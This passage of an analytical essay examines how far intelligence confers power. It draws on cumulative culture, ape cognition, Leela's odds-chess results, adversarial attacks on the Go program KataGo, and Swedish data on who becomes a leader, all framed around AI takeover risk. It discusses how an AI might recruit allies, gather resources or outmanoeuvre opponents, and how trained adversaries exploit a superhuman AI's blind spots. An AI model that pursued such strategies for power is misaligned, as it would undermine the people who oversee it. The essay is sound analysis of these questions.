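If r is 0.95 and g is 4%, then r(1 + g) is 0.988, and knowledge levels off at about 83 times what one generation could discover alone. If g is 6%, r(1 + g) is 1.007, and knowledge keeps growing, doubling roughly every hundred generations. These numbers are invented, but they show how a slight improvement in learning could take a species past the threshold for continued growth while its relatives stay below it. It is an open question whether there is another such threshold above humans.

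### Can a culture lose what it knows?

Tasmania is the usual example of a society losing knowledge. Rising seas cut the island off from mainland Australia roughly 10,000 years ago. Archaeologists find bone tools and fish bones at older Tasmanian sites but not at sites from about the last 3,000 years, and the Tasmanians that Europeans met had far fewer kinds of tools than people on the mainland.

In 2004, Henrich proposed that the population had become too small and isolated to maintain difficult skills. In his model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few are better, and a larger population has more chances to produce a better one. Average skill changes in each generation by

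−α + β(0.577 + ln N),

where α is how far a typical copy falls short, β is how much copies vary, N is the number of people learning from one another, and ln is the natural logarithm. Skill grows only if N is above exp(α/β − 0.577). When α/β is 7, the population needs about 600 learners. When it is 9, it needs about 4,600. A harder skill can therefore disappear from an island while an easier one survives.

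Critics offer explanations that don't involve a failure of learning. Tasmanians may have stopped fishing because seals and shellfish gave them more food for less work. The bone tools may have been for making fitted clothes that people no longer needed in a warmer climate. Some comparisons of hunter-gatherer societies suggest that a harsh environment predicts a complicated toolkit better than a large population does. Few sites record the change, so it is difficult to choose between the accounts. The Tasmanians lived successfully on the island for thousands of years with the smaller toolkit, so losing complex tools didn't necessarily make them less fit.

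An experiment avoids some of these difficulties because the researcher sets the group size. In 2013, Maxime Derex and colleagues had people play a computer game in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. The players saw how to make a simple arrowhead and a more complicated fishing net, then made their own while learning from others in their group. Larger groups lost less of what they had seen, improved on it more often and were more likely to keep both skills going. This is good evidence that group size can affect how skills accumulate, but it doesn't show that it did in Tasmania, where thousands of people were learning from relatives over a lifetime.

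### Toddlers against apes

Explorers show what human brains achieve when the knowledge is missing, but testing humans who haven't learned much yet helps show what the brain itself contributes. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the same set of tests to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. If humans simply have more general intelligence, the children should have led by about the same amount on every kind of task, but if humans specialize in learning from one another, the children should have led mainly on social tasks.

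| Share of correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Understanding what others see and intend | 65% | 40% | 36% |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |

The physical tasks included tracking hidden rewards, comparing quantities and choosing tools. Children and chimpanzees did equally well on these overall, though the chimpanzees were much better at using a stick. Children's lead was largest in the copying task, which had only three trials. In each trial, the child or animal watched someone solve a simple problem whose solution wasn't obvious, then tried to solve it. Cumulative culture depends on copying more than on any other skill.

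The children did beat both ape species at some physical tasks, including using a noise to work out where a reward was hidden. Herrmann and colleagues therefore accept that the distinctive human ability might be understanding unseen causes in general, including other people's intentions. They also acknowledge that humans built and ran the tests, but the apes were bolder than the children with new people and objects, so shyness probably doesn't explain the apes' low social scores.

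The chimpanzees were nearly grown, at ten years old on average, while the children were toddlers, still years from having adult brains. Their tie therefore doesn't show that adult humans and chimpanzees are equally good at physical reasoning. Comparing adults wouldn't settle the question, because the humans' results would also reflect decades of learning from other people. Even the children had been using language for about a year. The results do, however, undermine the idea that a human is just an ape with every ability increased by the same amount.

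### Is "culture, not intelligence" a false choice?

*Limits to Learning*, an online essay that draws on Henrich, goes further and claims that the difference in individual intelligence between chimpanzees and humans is "small to none". It argues that people learn nearly everything clever they do, including counting, by copying others. It offers a thought experiment in which you choose between early access to the next fifty years of research papers and an IQ of 200.

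The main reply to the cultural explanation is that a chimpanzee would get nothing from the papers, however long it had access, while most people could gain a lot. If culture were enough, an ape that grew up among humans should pick it up as a child does. In 1931, the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg began raising a young chimpanzee, Gua, alongside their baby son. She learned to respond to many words and was ahead of him at some tasks, but after nine months she still didn't speak. Later researchers got around the limits of an ape's throat by teaching signs and symbols. Some apes learned a lot of them, but none became an ordinary member of a human culture or founded an ape version of one.

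The apes in the study by Herrmann and colleagues had also grown up in close contact with human carers. That isn't equivalent to a child's upbringing, but even after years of contact the apes scored only 10% on copying, while the toddlers scored 86%. The child and the chimpanzee in the Kellogg house had much the same surroundings, so the difference in what they learned must have come largely from their brains and bodies.

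The ability to absorb a culture therefore depends partly on individual brains. It takes memory, attention, an understanding of what a teacher is trying to do and some judgement about whom to copy. These are all forms of intelligence if intelligence is the ability to learn, predict and plan. *Limits to Learning* concedes most of this when it says that evolution has already adapted human brains to absorb culture quickly, so it can't also say that the individual difference is close to nothing. It would be better to say that much of the difference lies in learning from others.

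The essay mentions feral children as evidence that people become clever only through culture, and a comment on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* says that such a child behaves no more intelligently than a chimpanzee. Feral children are a poor test of this, because a child who grows up without people has usually also suffered neglect that could damage any mind. But if the description is even roughly right, human intelligence as we know it needs both an unusual brain and a society to learn from, so it makes little sense to ask which matters more.

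There is some theoretical support for the idea that a species may need a fairly good individual brain before culture can begin to make up for the brain's limits. *Representational capacity shapes both the "whether" and "how" of social learning* (2026) finds that social learning takes hold among individuals of intermediate ability. Those who know too little can't support it reliably because their behaviour isn't worth copying, and highly capable ones hardly need it. The paper also cites findings that cumulative culture appears only once individuals reach certain thresholds of problem-solving ability.

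This did not necessarily happen in one jump. In Henrich's view, early culture favoured brains that were better at learning from others, and those brains then supported more culture. *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* (2025) describes ways of passing on knowledge that became more complex over 3.3 million years. Such gradual change is compatible with the threshold view if the threshold is the point where a group gains knowledge faster than it loses it, as in the simple model above, rather than a new organ or a sudden mutation.

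### Is cooperation the real advantage?

People can organize 300 helpers to hunt a tiger because they can get that many people to follow a plan. A comment on the chimpanzee essay describes the human "superpower" as remembering many things and cooperating on a large scale, and argues that most other human advantages follow from these.

Cooperation alone is a poor explanation for human control of the planet. Ants cooperate in enormous colonies and are very successful, but they don't decide the future of tigers. The comment suggests that ants might have won if they had bigger brains. Franklin's crew had naval discipline, and the party in Darien was a willing team, but both groups cooperated without knowing what to do. Social skill isn't sufficient either. Herrmann and colleagues note that dogs do better than chimpanzees on social tasks but worse on physical ones.

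Cooperation and culture are complementary explanations for human dominance. In *The origins of human cumulative culture*, Migliano and Vinicius (2022) argue that the hunter-gatherer way of life came first and that the mental skills behind culture evolved to suit it. Hunter-gatherers live and work with people who aren't their relatives, divide up tasks and move often between camps. Good ideas can spread from one camp to others, and people can specialise because others have the skills they lack. A band of apes that rarely exchanges members peacefully with its neighbours has fewer chances to combine what different groups know.

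Culture also makes larger-scale cooperation possible. Over the last 12,000 years, some societies grew from small communities into states of millions, far too quickly for brains to have changed much. Laws, religions, money and ideas of fair dealing let strangers work together, and each generation has to learn them. The evidence therefore best fits a combination of the three explanations. Human brains are unusually good at learning from others, earlier generations stored a lot of knowledge for them to learn, and human groups are large enough to keep and use it.

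### Does general intelligence pay in the long run?

Klotz accepts that humans dominate the planet but doubts that general intelligence is a good strategy over evolutionary time. *Homo sapiens* has lasted about 300,000 years, while horseshoe crabs have lasted more than 450 million. Traits such as a small body and a flexible diet helped animals survive mass extinctions, but brain size isn't among the factors researchers identified. Larger-brained mammals are also at greater risk of extinction, because they have longer pregnancies and smaller litters.

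He thinks that general intelligence may be the only biological strategy that threatens the survival of the species that has it, which he calls the "existential risk paradox". Humans took about 290,000 years to develop agriculture and only another 10,000 to develop nuclear weapons. He thinks that even well-aligned artificial general intelligence would have the same problem.

The comparison with horseshoe crabs is uneven because they are a group of related genera, while *Homo sapiens* is a single species. It would be fairer to compare horseshoe crabs with primates or mammals, which have also existed for a very long time. Klotz admits that he can see only the simple lineages that survived, and that many others may have died out. Past mass extinctions can't show whether general intelligence helps a species survive, since no animal alive at the time had it. Klotz says the most compelling objection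 is that a sufficiently intelligent species might prevent a catastrophe such as an asteroid impact, but he replies that no species has yet shown it can prevent its own extinction.

Even if he is right, a species can survive without dominating anything, as horseshoe crabs have, or dominate for a while and then destroy itself, as humans might. His argument challenges the claim that intelligence is good for the species that has it, but it doesn't change the fact that humans control tigers. It also doesn't separate the effects of brains from those of culture, because his description of general intelligence includes cumulative cultural learning.

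### A human without a society

The castaway on the island of tigers, like any adult, has already learned language and other skills from society. A person with a human brain who had learned nothing from others would have no language and would be unlikely to reach adulthood.

How much a person's existing knowledge helps depends on the place. Knowing how to sharpen a stick or dig a pit is useful almost anywhere, but a newcomer won't know which local plants are safe. Burke, Wills and King had guns, a month's supplies, one another and neighbours willing to feed them. No large predators were hunting them, yet two of the three died in about ten weeks.

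The lone human also has no other people to help correct mistakes. Nobody else can try a different berry, notice that a ledge floods or keep watch at night. The human has no skilled elder to copy, and anything they discover is lost if a tiger kills them. An AI trained on much of what people have written could at least draw on what others have learned.

But the human still has an advantage, because the tigers have no cumulative culture either, and a person can learn more about tigers in a month than tigers are likely to learn about people. An individual can also work some things out without help, as Blackjack did with her fox traps. These are good reasons to expect a human to learn quickly on the island, but humanity's control over tigers doesn't show that one human would learn quickly enough.

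## In games, how large a handicap can better thinking overcome?

In the cases so far, intelligence was always combined with something else. Corbett had a rifle, Blackjack had other people's traps, and the Yandruwandha had generations of knowledge about nardoo. Board games come closer to isolating thought. Both players know the rules, and an organiser can make the contest even by starting the better player with fewer pieces, a handicap chess players call *material odds*. The size of the handicap needed to make the contest even shows how much material better thinking can replace, at least in chess.

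Chess also has a good measure of skill, the Elo rating. A player with D more points than the opponent has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A lead of 100 points gives 64%, 400 gives 91% and 1,000 gives 99.7%. An International Master, one title below grandmaster, typically has a rating of about 2400. According to *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)*, the highest rating a human has ever reached is 2882, and the chess program Stockfish has about 3700.

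### The missing queen

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, used these ratings to argue that "superintelligence is not omnipotence". They took the rating of DeepMind's program AlphaZero to be about 3500 and valued a pawn at about 200 points, an estimate by the grandmaster Larry Kaufman. If a queen is worth ten pawns, AlphaZero without its queen would play at a rating of 1500, and a grandmaster rated 2500 "should reliably crush" it.

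This result was only calculated, but ordinary chess programs do play badly without a queen. In *When do brains beat brawn in chess*, an amateur rated about 1100 describes playing Stockfish at various handicaps. The amateur's chance of winning an even game would have been one in a million at best. It was 2% with an extra rook, about 50% with two extra bishops, and 90% with an extra queen. One person's games can't give precise percentages, but they fit the claim that enough material beats an enormous advantage in skill.

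### Leela's results

Leela Chess Zero is a free program that works much like AlphaZero. Its developers have built versions for odds games that anyone can play against on the website Lichess. Kaufman, whose pawn estimate Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used, runs these versions on his home computers.

The results in the table come from Marcogio9's *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (2024), Kaufman's post in the forum thread *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (2025), and two reports by Leela Chess Zero on its site, *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). The times are what the human had for the whole game, plus the seconds added after each move.

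| Leela starts without | Human's time | Human opponents | Leela's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A knight | 15 min + 10 s | Grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, 2024 | 14 wins, 2 draws, 2 losses |
| A knight | 3 min + 2 s | Grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura, May 2025 | 13 wins, 2 draws, 1 loss |
| A rook | Mostly 3 min + 2 s | Grandmasters in the world's top 50, February to December 2025 | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
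| A rook | 90 min + 30 s | 17 players with an average rating of 2166, November 2025 | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
| A queen, while the human lacks a knight | 3 min + 1 s | Grandmaster Jeffery Xiong, 2026 | Lost 14–20 |

According to Marcogio9, the previous best result at knight odds and a similar pace was by the program Komodo Dragon, which scored 3 wins, 8 draws and 10 losses over three matches against grandmasters.

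In blitz, where each player has only a few minutes, Leela can compete without a queen. By December 2025, Kaufman thought that a human needed to be close to International Master level to break even against it. A grandmaster rated 100 points higher would then score about 64%, far below the 99.7% that the 2023 calculation implies.

Humans do much better against Leela's handicapped play when they have more time. Playing without a rook, Leela had a performance rating of 2909 in blitz against the top grandmasters, but only 2321 in the slow games in Jerusalem. Leela still moved at blitz speed in Jerusalem, while playing up to 12 games at once, so only the humans used the extra time. Kaufman estimates that in slow chess, Leela would be evenly matched with a player rated about 2400 if it started without a rook, and about 2600 if it started without a knight.

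These estimates allow a rough check of the arithmetic about the queen. Kaufman now values a missing rook at about 4 pawns and a missing queen at about 8. If Leela's rating in an even game is about 3500, losing the rook lowers it by 1,100 points in slow chess, or 275 per pawn, which is more than the 200 that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed. A grandmaster with plenty of time should therefore beat Leela easily if it plays without its queen. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were right about slow chess but overconfident about fast chess, where the missing queen helps the human far less.

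### How does Leela win from a losing position?

An amateur rated 1100 nearly always beat Stockfish when it played without a queen, but Leela, with the same handicap, can compete in blitz with players rated more than a thousand points higher. Stockfish is at least as strong as Leela in an even game. The difference in their handicap results comes from how the two programs treat their opponents.

A program like Leela searches a tree of possible moves and replies, visiting promising branches more often, and scores each move by averaging its evaluations of the positions that follow. Once an ordinary search finds the opponent's best reply, it visits that reply more and more, so the move's score comes to reflect nearly perfect defence. When the program plays without a queen, almost every move loses against perfect defence, so the scores give it little basis for choosing a move that is hard to answer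 over one that is easy.

Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, describes a change that fixes this. On the opponent's turns, the program searches normally up to a set number of visits, then freezes each move's share of those visits. Suppose the limit is 40, and 30 visits have gone to a natural-looking capture and 10 to a quiet move. From then on, the program assumes the opponent captures three-quarters of the time, even if deeper search shows that the capture loses. It keeps searching deeply for its own moves, so it finds traps that a decent player would probably fall into.

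Joshi tested an ordinary search and one with frozen replies at queen odds against a fixed opponent. The ordinary search won 23% of its games with 100 positions per move, 35% with 800 and 25% with 20,000. The version with frozen replies won 37%, 58% and 82%. The ordinary search did worse at 20,000 positions than at 800 because it planned for an opponent who never made mistakes. Similarly, a castaway who expected every tiger to do the most dangerous thing possible might never leave the ledge to fetch water.

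Training matters too. Marcogio9 explains that the developers trained Leela's networks on games against an engine that imitates strong human players. According to *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*, the engine imitates a grandmaster for the smaller handicaps and a weaker master for queen odds. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler says that in odds games, playing the best move matters much less than keeping up the tension, and that Leela often has to give away a couple more pawns to do so.

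Leela's success comes from a good model of how people make mistakes, and from its developers' choice of networks, openings and settings, as well as from raw calculation. Its wins are therefore better evidence of what intelligence can do with prior knowledge of an opponent than of what it can do alone.

### Why small mistakes add up

Every human who won at rook odds in Jerusalem had an accuracy of at least 97%, by Lichess's computer measure. Some players lost with accuracies of 90% to 92%. Leela tended to reduce its disadvantage gradually until one serious error by its opponent made the game close.

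A simple model shows why time and material both help. Suppose a game lasts 70 moves and the human has a 3% chance of a serious error on each. The chance of making none is 0.97^70, or 12%. If more thinking time cuts the error rate to 1%, that rises to 49%. Extra material lets the human survive some errors. At the 3% rate, the human has a 38% chance of making at most one error and a 65% chance of making at most two.

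The arithmetic is the same as in the castaway's first month, except that here the player with more force has to avoid disaster for long enough. In the queen-for-knight games of 2026, people needed more than 70 moves on average to beat Leela, so even one extra second per move helped a great deal. Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games, mostly against International Masters. Kaufman then allowed the extra second, but Xiong still needed several days and more than 400 games to win the prize for finishing ahead. Xiong, who had a losing record on his first day, credited his eventual win to practice against the queen-odds version, so the humans were learning about their opponent too.

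### Which handicaps are still too large?

*Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* covers versions of Leela with even fewer pieces. In a comment on it, someone who had played about 15 ordinary games of chess in their life describes beating Leela, after about ten attempts, when it played without its knights and bishops. The commenter knew some advice from chess books, such as exchanging pieces when ahead. Once few pieces were left, they could check each of Leela's possible moves for danger, and Leela had no clever moves left.

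According to the data post, such statistics may overstate Leela's strength. People who start to win regularly get bored or choose a smaller handicap, while those who keep losing may find it interesting and carry on. People also copy Leela's fast pace and play worse than they would against a human. The Jerusalem event avoided some of these problems by offering prize money and having the players meet in person, but many of the players were young and probably better than their ratings.

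The handicap that intelligence can overcome also depends on who has the extra pieces. A queen is far too large a handicap for Leela against a grandmaster in slow chess, but not against a club player who has to move quickly. Better thinking helps more when there are many possible moves, so an opponent who can simplify the position removes much of the advantage. Tigers can't deliberately simplify a situation, but a small, bare island might leave a smarter opponent with few options.

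### One expert against a crowd

Removing pieces weakens the better player's army but doesn't add opponents. When a crowd plays chess by voting on each move, extra players add thought but no force, unlike extra tigers in an attack.

In 1999, world chess champion Garry Kasparov played one game against more than 50,000 people on the internet. They had a day to vote on each move, and several young experts gave them advice. Kasparov won after 62 moves. In 2025, Magnus Carlsen drew against more than 143,000 people at freestyle chess, which shuffles the pieces' starting positions.

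Two games are too few to show whether crowds have improved. Careful play often leads to draws, and the crowd had much longer to think than in a normal game. Still, Carlsen was almost certainly better than any individual voter, so pooling seems to have helped the crowd, though not enough to beat him.

Voting can correct mistakes that people make independently, but it reinforces the ones they share. Suppose 101 people choose between two moves, and each has a 55% chance of picking the better one. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 84% of the time. But if the better move looks wrong and each person has only a 45% chance of picking it, the majority is right 16% of the time. A much stronger player wins largely by finding good moves that look wrong to weaker players.

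This is probably why even people who stress the limits of intelligence expect a crowd to lose to a machine. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, a forum version of the argument about the missing queen, describes a hypothetical match in which all the world's grandmasters work together on one move a day against AlphaZero. The writer would bet their life savings that AlphaZero would win 100 games before the humans won one. Nobody has run the experiment, but the bet seems reasonable if both sides start with equal pieces.

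### Do people underestimate how far skill goes?

Eliezer Yudkowsky's November 2025 story *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* makes fun of the idea that combining players must make up for a lack of skill. Mr. Humman, a small-town player, thinks his chances against a visiting International Master are "forty-sixty". A young woman named Tessa points out that he would need a rating of about 2330 for those odds, far above his own. Humman replies that one number can't describe a player, and that everyone in the "top tier" has different strengths and weaknesses.

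Humman loses to a visitor, Mr. Assi, and barely notices how badly. Assi edits an essay on his laptop during the game and prolongs the game so that Humman can learn something. Humman then suggests that they form a team, since each could cover the other's weaknesses. Assi replies that one chess player can simply be better than another, and that Humman is unlikely to have any useful advice for him.

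The ratings support Yudkowsky's claim that skill extends a long way above what people can easily see, although a story about a foolish man isn't evidence that real people are as foolish. A weak player can barely see the difference in skill between two very strong opponents, because both win every time. The best human rating in history is about 480 points above an International Master's, and Stockfish is about 820 points above that. *Just how good are modern chess computers* notes that by 2016, no human had won a game against a top program in almost a decade.

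Assi also says that the possibilities of chess "are not as wide as the Earth", and that Humman knows many things he doesn't. This limits what the chess comparison can show. A group can help its best thinker more outside chess than in it, because someone who is worse at planning may still know which berries are poisonous.

### When the weaker player wins

Tessa defends ratings by saying that if one player usually beats a second, and the second usually beats a third, the first will probably beat the third. This is usually true in chess, but there is an exception in Go, a board game in which players place stones to surround territory.

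KataGo is a Go program that plays far better than any human. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained another program specifically to beat it, and their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2023). Amateurs can easily beat this attacking program, and KataGo can easily beat the amateurs, so no set of ratings could account for all three results.

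The attacker leads KataGo into forming a large ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring. KataGo doesn't detect the danger until it is too late to save the ring. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur player, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help.

In a 2024 follow-up, the same research group tested three defences: training KataGo on positions from the attack, repeatedly training it against new attackers, and using a different kind of neural network. Some of these stopped the original attack, but newly trained attackers still won roughly 80% or more of their games, usually with a variation of the same trick.

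Chess programs have weaknesses too. *Diversifying AI* (2023) describes how humans developed tactics to exploit blind spots in computer reasoning. It also discusses fortresses, positions in which a player with fewer pieces can hold out indefinitely. Leela failed to solve some of these even after examining a million continuations.

But the Go attacker won only after vast numbers of training games against a program that it could consult freely and that never learned from its defeats. Similarly, the lure that *Epomis* larvae use to catch and eat frogs evolved through countless generations of selection. These cases show that a stronger thinker can have a fatal weakness, but finding one takes many attempts or close study of how the opponent works. Humans might get that chance with an AI that they can copy and test, but tigers wouldn't get it with a castaway who learned from each narrow escape.

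### Winning without thinking

In the game of Chicken, a player can win by making thought irrelevant. Two drivers speed towards each other, and the first to swerve loses. The payoffs below are invented, with the first driver's listed first.

| | Second driver swerves | Second driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| First driver swerves | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| First driver goes straight | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

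If the second driver visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window, the first can only choose between swerving for −1 and crashing for −10. A rational driver swerves, so the second driver wins. The threat doesn't have to be very convincing. If the first driver thinks there is a probability q that the other will go straight, swerving is worth −q and going straight is worth 1 − 11q, so swerving is better whenever q is above 10%.

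If we subtract 1 from every payoff, this is the Hawk-Dove game again, with a prize V of 2 and an injury cost C of 20. The stable share of hawks is still V/C, here 10%. The clever side could also commit first here, but a commitment works only if the opponent sees and understands it. A tiger that doesn't know what a spear can do won't back away from one. The human does know what the tiger can do, so if a fight would badly injure both, the human may have to give way.

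### What chess and Go leave out

*Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2020) describes chess as a game in which one side's gain is the other's loss and each player has full information. But someone on an island of tigers doesn't know where all the tigers are, and better thinking can't fully make up for things that nobody has observed. It also isn't obvious what "superhuman" would mean in games where both sides can gain, such as trade, as *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) points out.

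The rules also protect both players. Leela's opponent can't move twice in a row or switch it off, and Leela can't recruit the opponent's pieces. In most real conflicts, weaker parties can combine against whoever is winning. A clever agent can also recruit allies, which might help it more than any plan it could carry out alone.

Chess players also don't spend time gathering resources. The pieces are ready at the start, and a player who has lost a queen can get another only by moving a pawn across the board. The castaway begins with almost nothing but can make a spear, and a company or an AI can earn money and buy equipment. Such an agent has more ways to use its intelligence than a chess player does, provided it survives long enough to use them. Tigers can attack while the castaway is still making the spear.

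Leela also had as many attempts as it needed, whereas a human who makes a fatal mistake on the first night can't try again. By December 2025, Leela's odds versions had played more than a million games, and its developers could change the settings after any defeat and start again.

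## Do the cleverest people end up dominating other people?

Chess tests only thinking, but winning at chess doesn't give anyone power over other people. If intelligence alone were enough to dominate others, we would expect the cleverest people to run companies, governments and armies. Sceptics about AI risk often point out that they mostly don't.

### Einstein's cat and the emus

Several of the sceptics' favourite examples come from Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), the text of a talk by the programmer Maciej Cegłowski, subtitled "The Idea That Eats Smart People". People still share it, and Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) introduced it to new readers.

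Cegłowski imagines Stephen Hawking trying to get his cat into a carrier. Even if Hawking had spent his career studying cats, he couldn't have talked an unwilling one into it. Cegłowski argues that Hawking's disability makes the comparison fairer, since an AI on a server would have no body and would also have to get its way by talking. He then considers Einstein, whom he describes as burly. Einstein would have to use strength rather than intelligence to grab the cat, and the cat might do quite well in the fight. Finally, he describes how Australian soldiers with machine guns failed to defeat the emus that were damaging farmers' crops.

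He concludes that even an AI with a body might struggle to make us do what it wants. A very large gap in intelligence might not help it either, because it might understand people as poorly as people understand cats.

The cat examples omit what a patient owner can do, which is to leave the carrier open for a week, feed the cat inside it and shut the door one morning. This takes preparation time but very little strength. A cat also can't understand an offer or a threat, so an agent that has to work by talking should find people easier to influence than cats. And the owner already decides where the cat lives and whether it can breed, so a cat that stays out of the carrier is still under human control.

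The emus did better, but Cegłowski exaggerates for comic effect. The "war" of 1932 involved a handful of soldiers with two machine guns and about 10,000 rounds. The birds scattered, and the officer in charge claimed fewer than a thousand kills before the army gave up. The government later paid hunters a bounty, which they claimed for more than 57,000 emus in six months of 1934. The soldiers' failure shows that a clever group can choose a bad method, but not what Australia could have done if it had cared as much about emus as about winning a real war.

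Cegłowski also had a roommate who was the smartest person he had ever met and who spent his time smoking cannabis and playing *World of Warcraft*. This is a good reason to doubt that intelligence always comes with ambition, but the roommate didn't try to gain power and fail. A person's chance of gaining power is

chance of trying × chance of succeeding after trying.

If very clever people were half as likely as others to seek power but four times as likely to succeed when they did, they would hold power only twice as often. Someone who looked only at how often they hold power would underestimate how much intelligence helps in gaining it. To separate the desire for power from the ability to gain it, we need to know how often clever people who sought power succeeded.

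### What Swedish army tests show about people in charge

Sweden has unusually good data on this because, for decades, its army tested almost every young man at about age 18. The tests covered reasoning, vocabulary, spatial ability and technical understanding. A psychologist also interviewed the men and rated qualities such as persistence, emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility. They took the tests long before they could become powerful, so power can't have caused their scores.

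*Are CEOs born leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2018) linked the results of 1.3 million men born between 1951 and 1978 to their later jobs. About 26,000 of them ran a company at some point from 2004 to 2010. The median chief executive of a company with assets of at least 10 billion kronor (about $1.3 billion) had scored higher than 83% of the men on the cognitive test. The psychologist had rated him higher than 92% of them, and he was taller than 74%.

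So these chief executives were clever, but not exceptionally so. As a group, they scored slightly lower on the cognitive test than doctors, lawyers and engineers. Only 17% came from the top 4% of scorers, though that is still about four times as many as we would expect if test scores made no difference.

The ratios that Adams and colleagues report imply that the sample contained about 145 large-company chief executives. A man picked at random therefore had roughly a 1 in 9,000 chance of being one of them during those seven years, while a man in the top 4% for intelligence had roughly a 1 in 2,100 chance. Intelligence improved the odds a lot, but more than 99.9% of the highest scorers did not run a large company in that period.

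Many of them presumably didn't want to. In Science Norway's report on the study, Knüpfer and his colleagues suggest that many of the smartest people can't imagine taking such a stressful and uncertain job. But this explains only part of the gap. When Adams and colleagues combined the three traits into one score, about 18,000 men who had gone into management scored higher than the median large-company chief executive, yet thousands of them didn't get that job. Of these men, 3,610 ran smaller companies, and some of the others may have been happy where they were. But a country has so few large companies that nearly everyone who competes to run one must lose, however clever the competitors are.

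### Are politicians any cleverer?

The results for politicians are similar. *Who Becomes A Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) studied roughly 50,000 people who won local or national office in Sweden, using the same army tests for the men. The average mayor scored 0.68 standard deviations above the average man, and the average member of parliament 0.84. If scores follow a normal distribution, the average mayor scored higher than about 75% of men, and the average member of parliament higher than about 80%. Average scores rose at each step from unsuccessful candidates to councillors, mayors and members of parliament.

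Family background explains only a small part of this. Elected politicians also outscored their own siblings, by 70% as much as they outscored the general population. Their fathers' earnings were close to those of the general population, so the politicians weren't mainly the children of the powerful.

Dal Bó and colleagues found that doctors had the best cognitive scores of the professions they compared, followed by academic economists and political scientists. All three groups scored higher than politicians, but the academics had among the lowest leadership scores.

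In both studies, the psychologist's rating mattered at least as much as the cognitive test. Adams and colleagues estimate that the rating deserves a weight of 58% in predicting who becomes a chief executive, compared with 31% for cognitive ability and 12% for height. One could argue that emotional stability and persistence are separate from intelligence, or that intelligence includes judging people well and persuading them. The tests can't settle this, partly because the psychologists saw each man's cognitive results before the interview and may have rated clever men more generously. But if emotional stability and persistence don't count as intelligence, much of what gets people into power seems to be something else.

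### Why a narrow range hides the effect of a large gap

These studies compare people with other people, so they are weak evidence about an agent far more intelligent than any of us. A reader commenting on The Argument, an online magazine, gave the usual reply to the sceptics, which is that intelligence does help people get what they want, but the differences in intelligence between humans are too small to make this obvious.

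We can conclude little about larger gaps from the Swedish figures. If the scores of members of parliament form the same bell curve as everyone else's, moved up by 0.84 standard deviations, then each extra standard deviation makes a man about e^0.84, or 2.3, times as likely to be in parliament. If this pattern continued, a man ten standard deviations above average would be about 4,400 times as likely as an average man to be a member. But nobody has ever scored that high, and even the highest scorer among 1.3 million men would probably be less than five standard deviations above average.

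The army test also gives everyone in the top 4% the same score, so we can't tell from the data whether the cleverest man in Sweden had a better chance of gaining power than someone who barely made the top group. The benefit of extra intelligence could grow rapidly above that level, or it could level off because the remaining obstacles have little to do with thinking.

So we can't tell from how much power clever people have whether a much greater intelligence would be powerless or would rule the world. We need to know what stops clever people from dominating others, and whether more intelligence would remove that obstacle.

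### How groups stop a would-be ruler

Other people can stop the cleverest from dominating by combining against them. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm argued that many small bands of hunter-gatherers remain fairly equal because their members act together to keep anyone from dominating the rest. Somebody usually wants to, but the others prefer having no master. He called this a *reverse dominance hierarchy*, because the group dominates the person who would otherwise have been on top.

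The group usually begins with mild measures. Among the !Kung of southern Africa, people make fun of the meat that a successful hunter brings back, so that he doesn't think he is above everyone else. If someone keeps bullying people, the others may criticise him openly, ignore his orders, or move away without him. They kill him only as a last resort. The anthropologist Richard Lee described a !Kung man who had killed three people before the others ambushed him. The men shot him with poisoned arrows, and after he died, men and women stabbed the body with spears, so that everyone shared responsibility.

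The fight model used earlier for the tigers helps explain why this works. Suppose a bully has a 5/6 (83%) chance of killing any one person who attacks alone. If five people attack together, each attacker's risk of death falls to about 24%. With ten attackers, it falls to about 5%, and the bully has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of surviving.

Each person who joins therefore makes joining safer for the next. The hard part is starting, since nobody wants to be the only person who turns up. Language solves much of this problem, because people can find out in private that others are also angry and agree on when to act. Weapons also help, because a poisoned arrow makes the bully's strength less important, especially if people attack him while he sleeps.

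Boehm's account is mainly evidence that a man can't dominate a group by strength alone. A clever man might avoid provoking a coalition, make enough friends to prevent one from forming, or make his enemies distrust each other. But the others are human too, and they can notice his scheming and talk about him when he isn't there. As long as everyone depends on a small group for food and protection, he can't easily escape their judgement.

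This balance isn't permanent. The fishing peoples of the Pacific coast of North America didn't farm, but many had chiefs and slaves. They could store a lot of dried salmon, and a person who controls stored food can reward supporters. In the last few thousand years, most people have lived under rulers. Those rulers escaped the fate of the !Kung bully because their coalitions were larger or better organised than their opponents', so they are poor examples of someone dominating alone.

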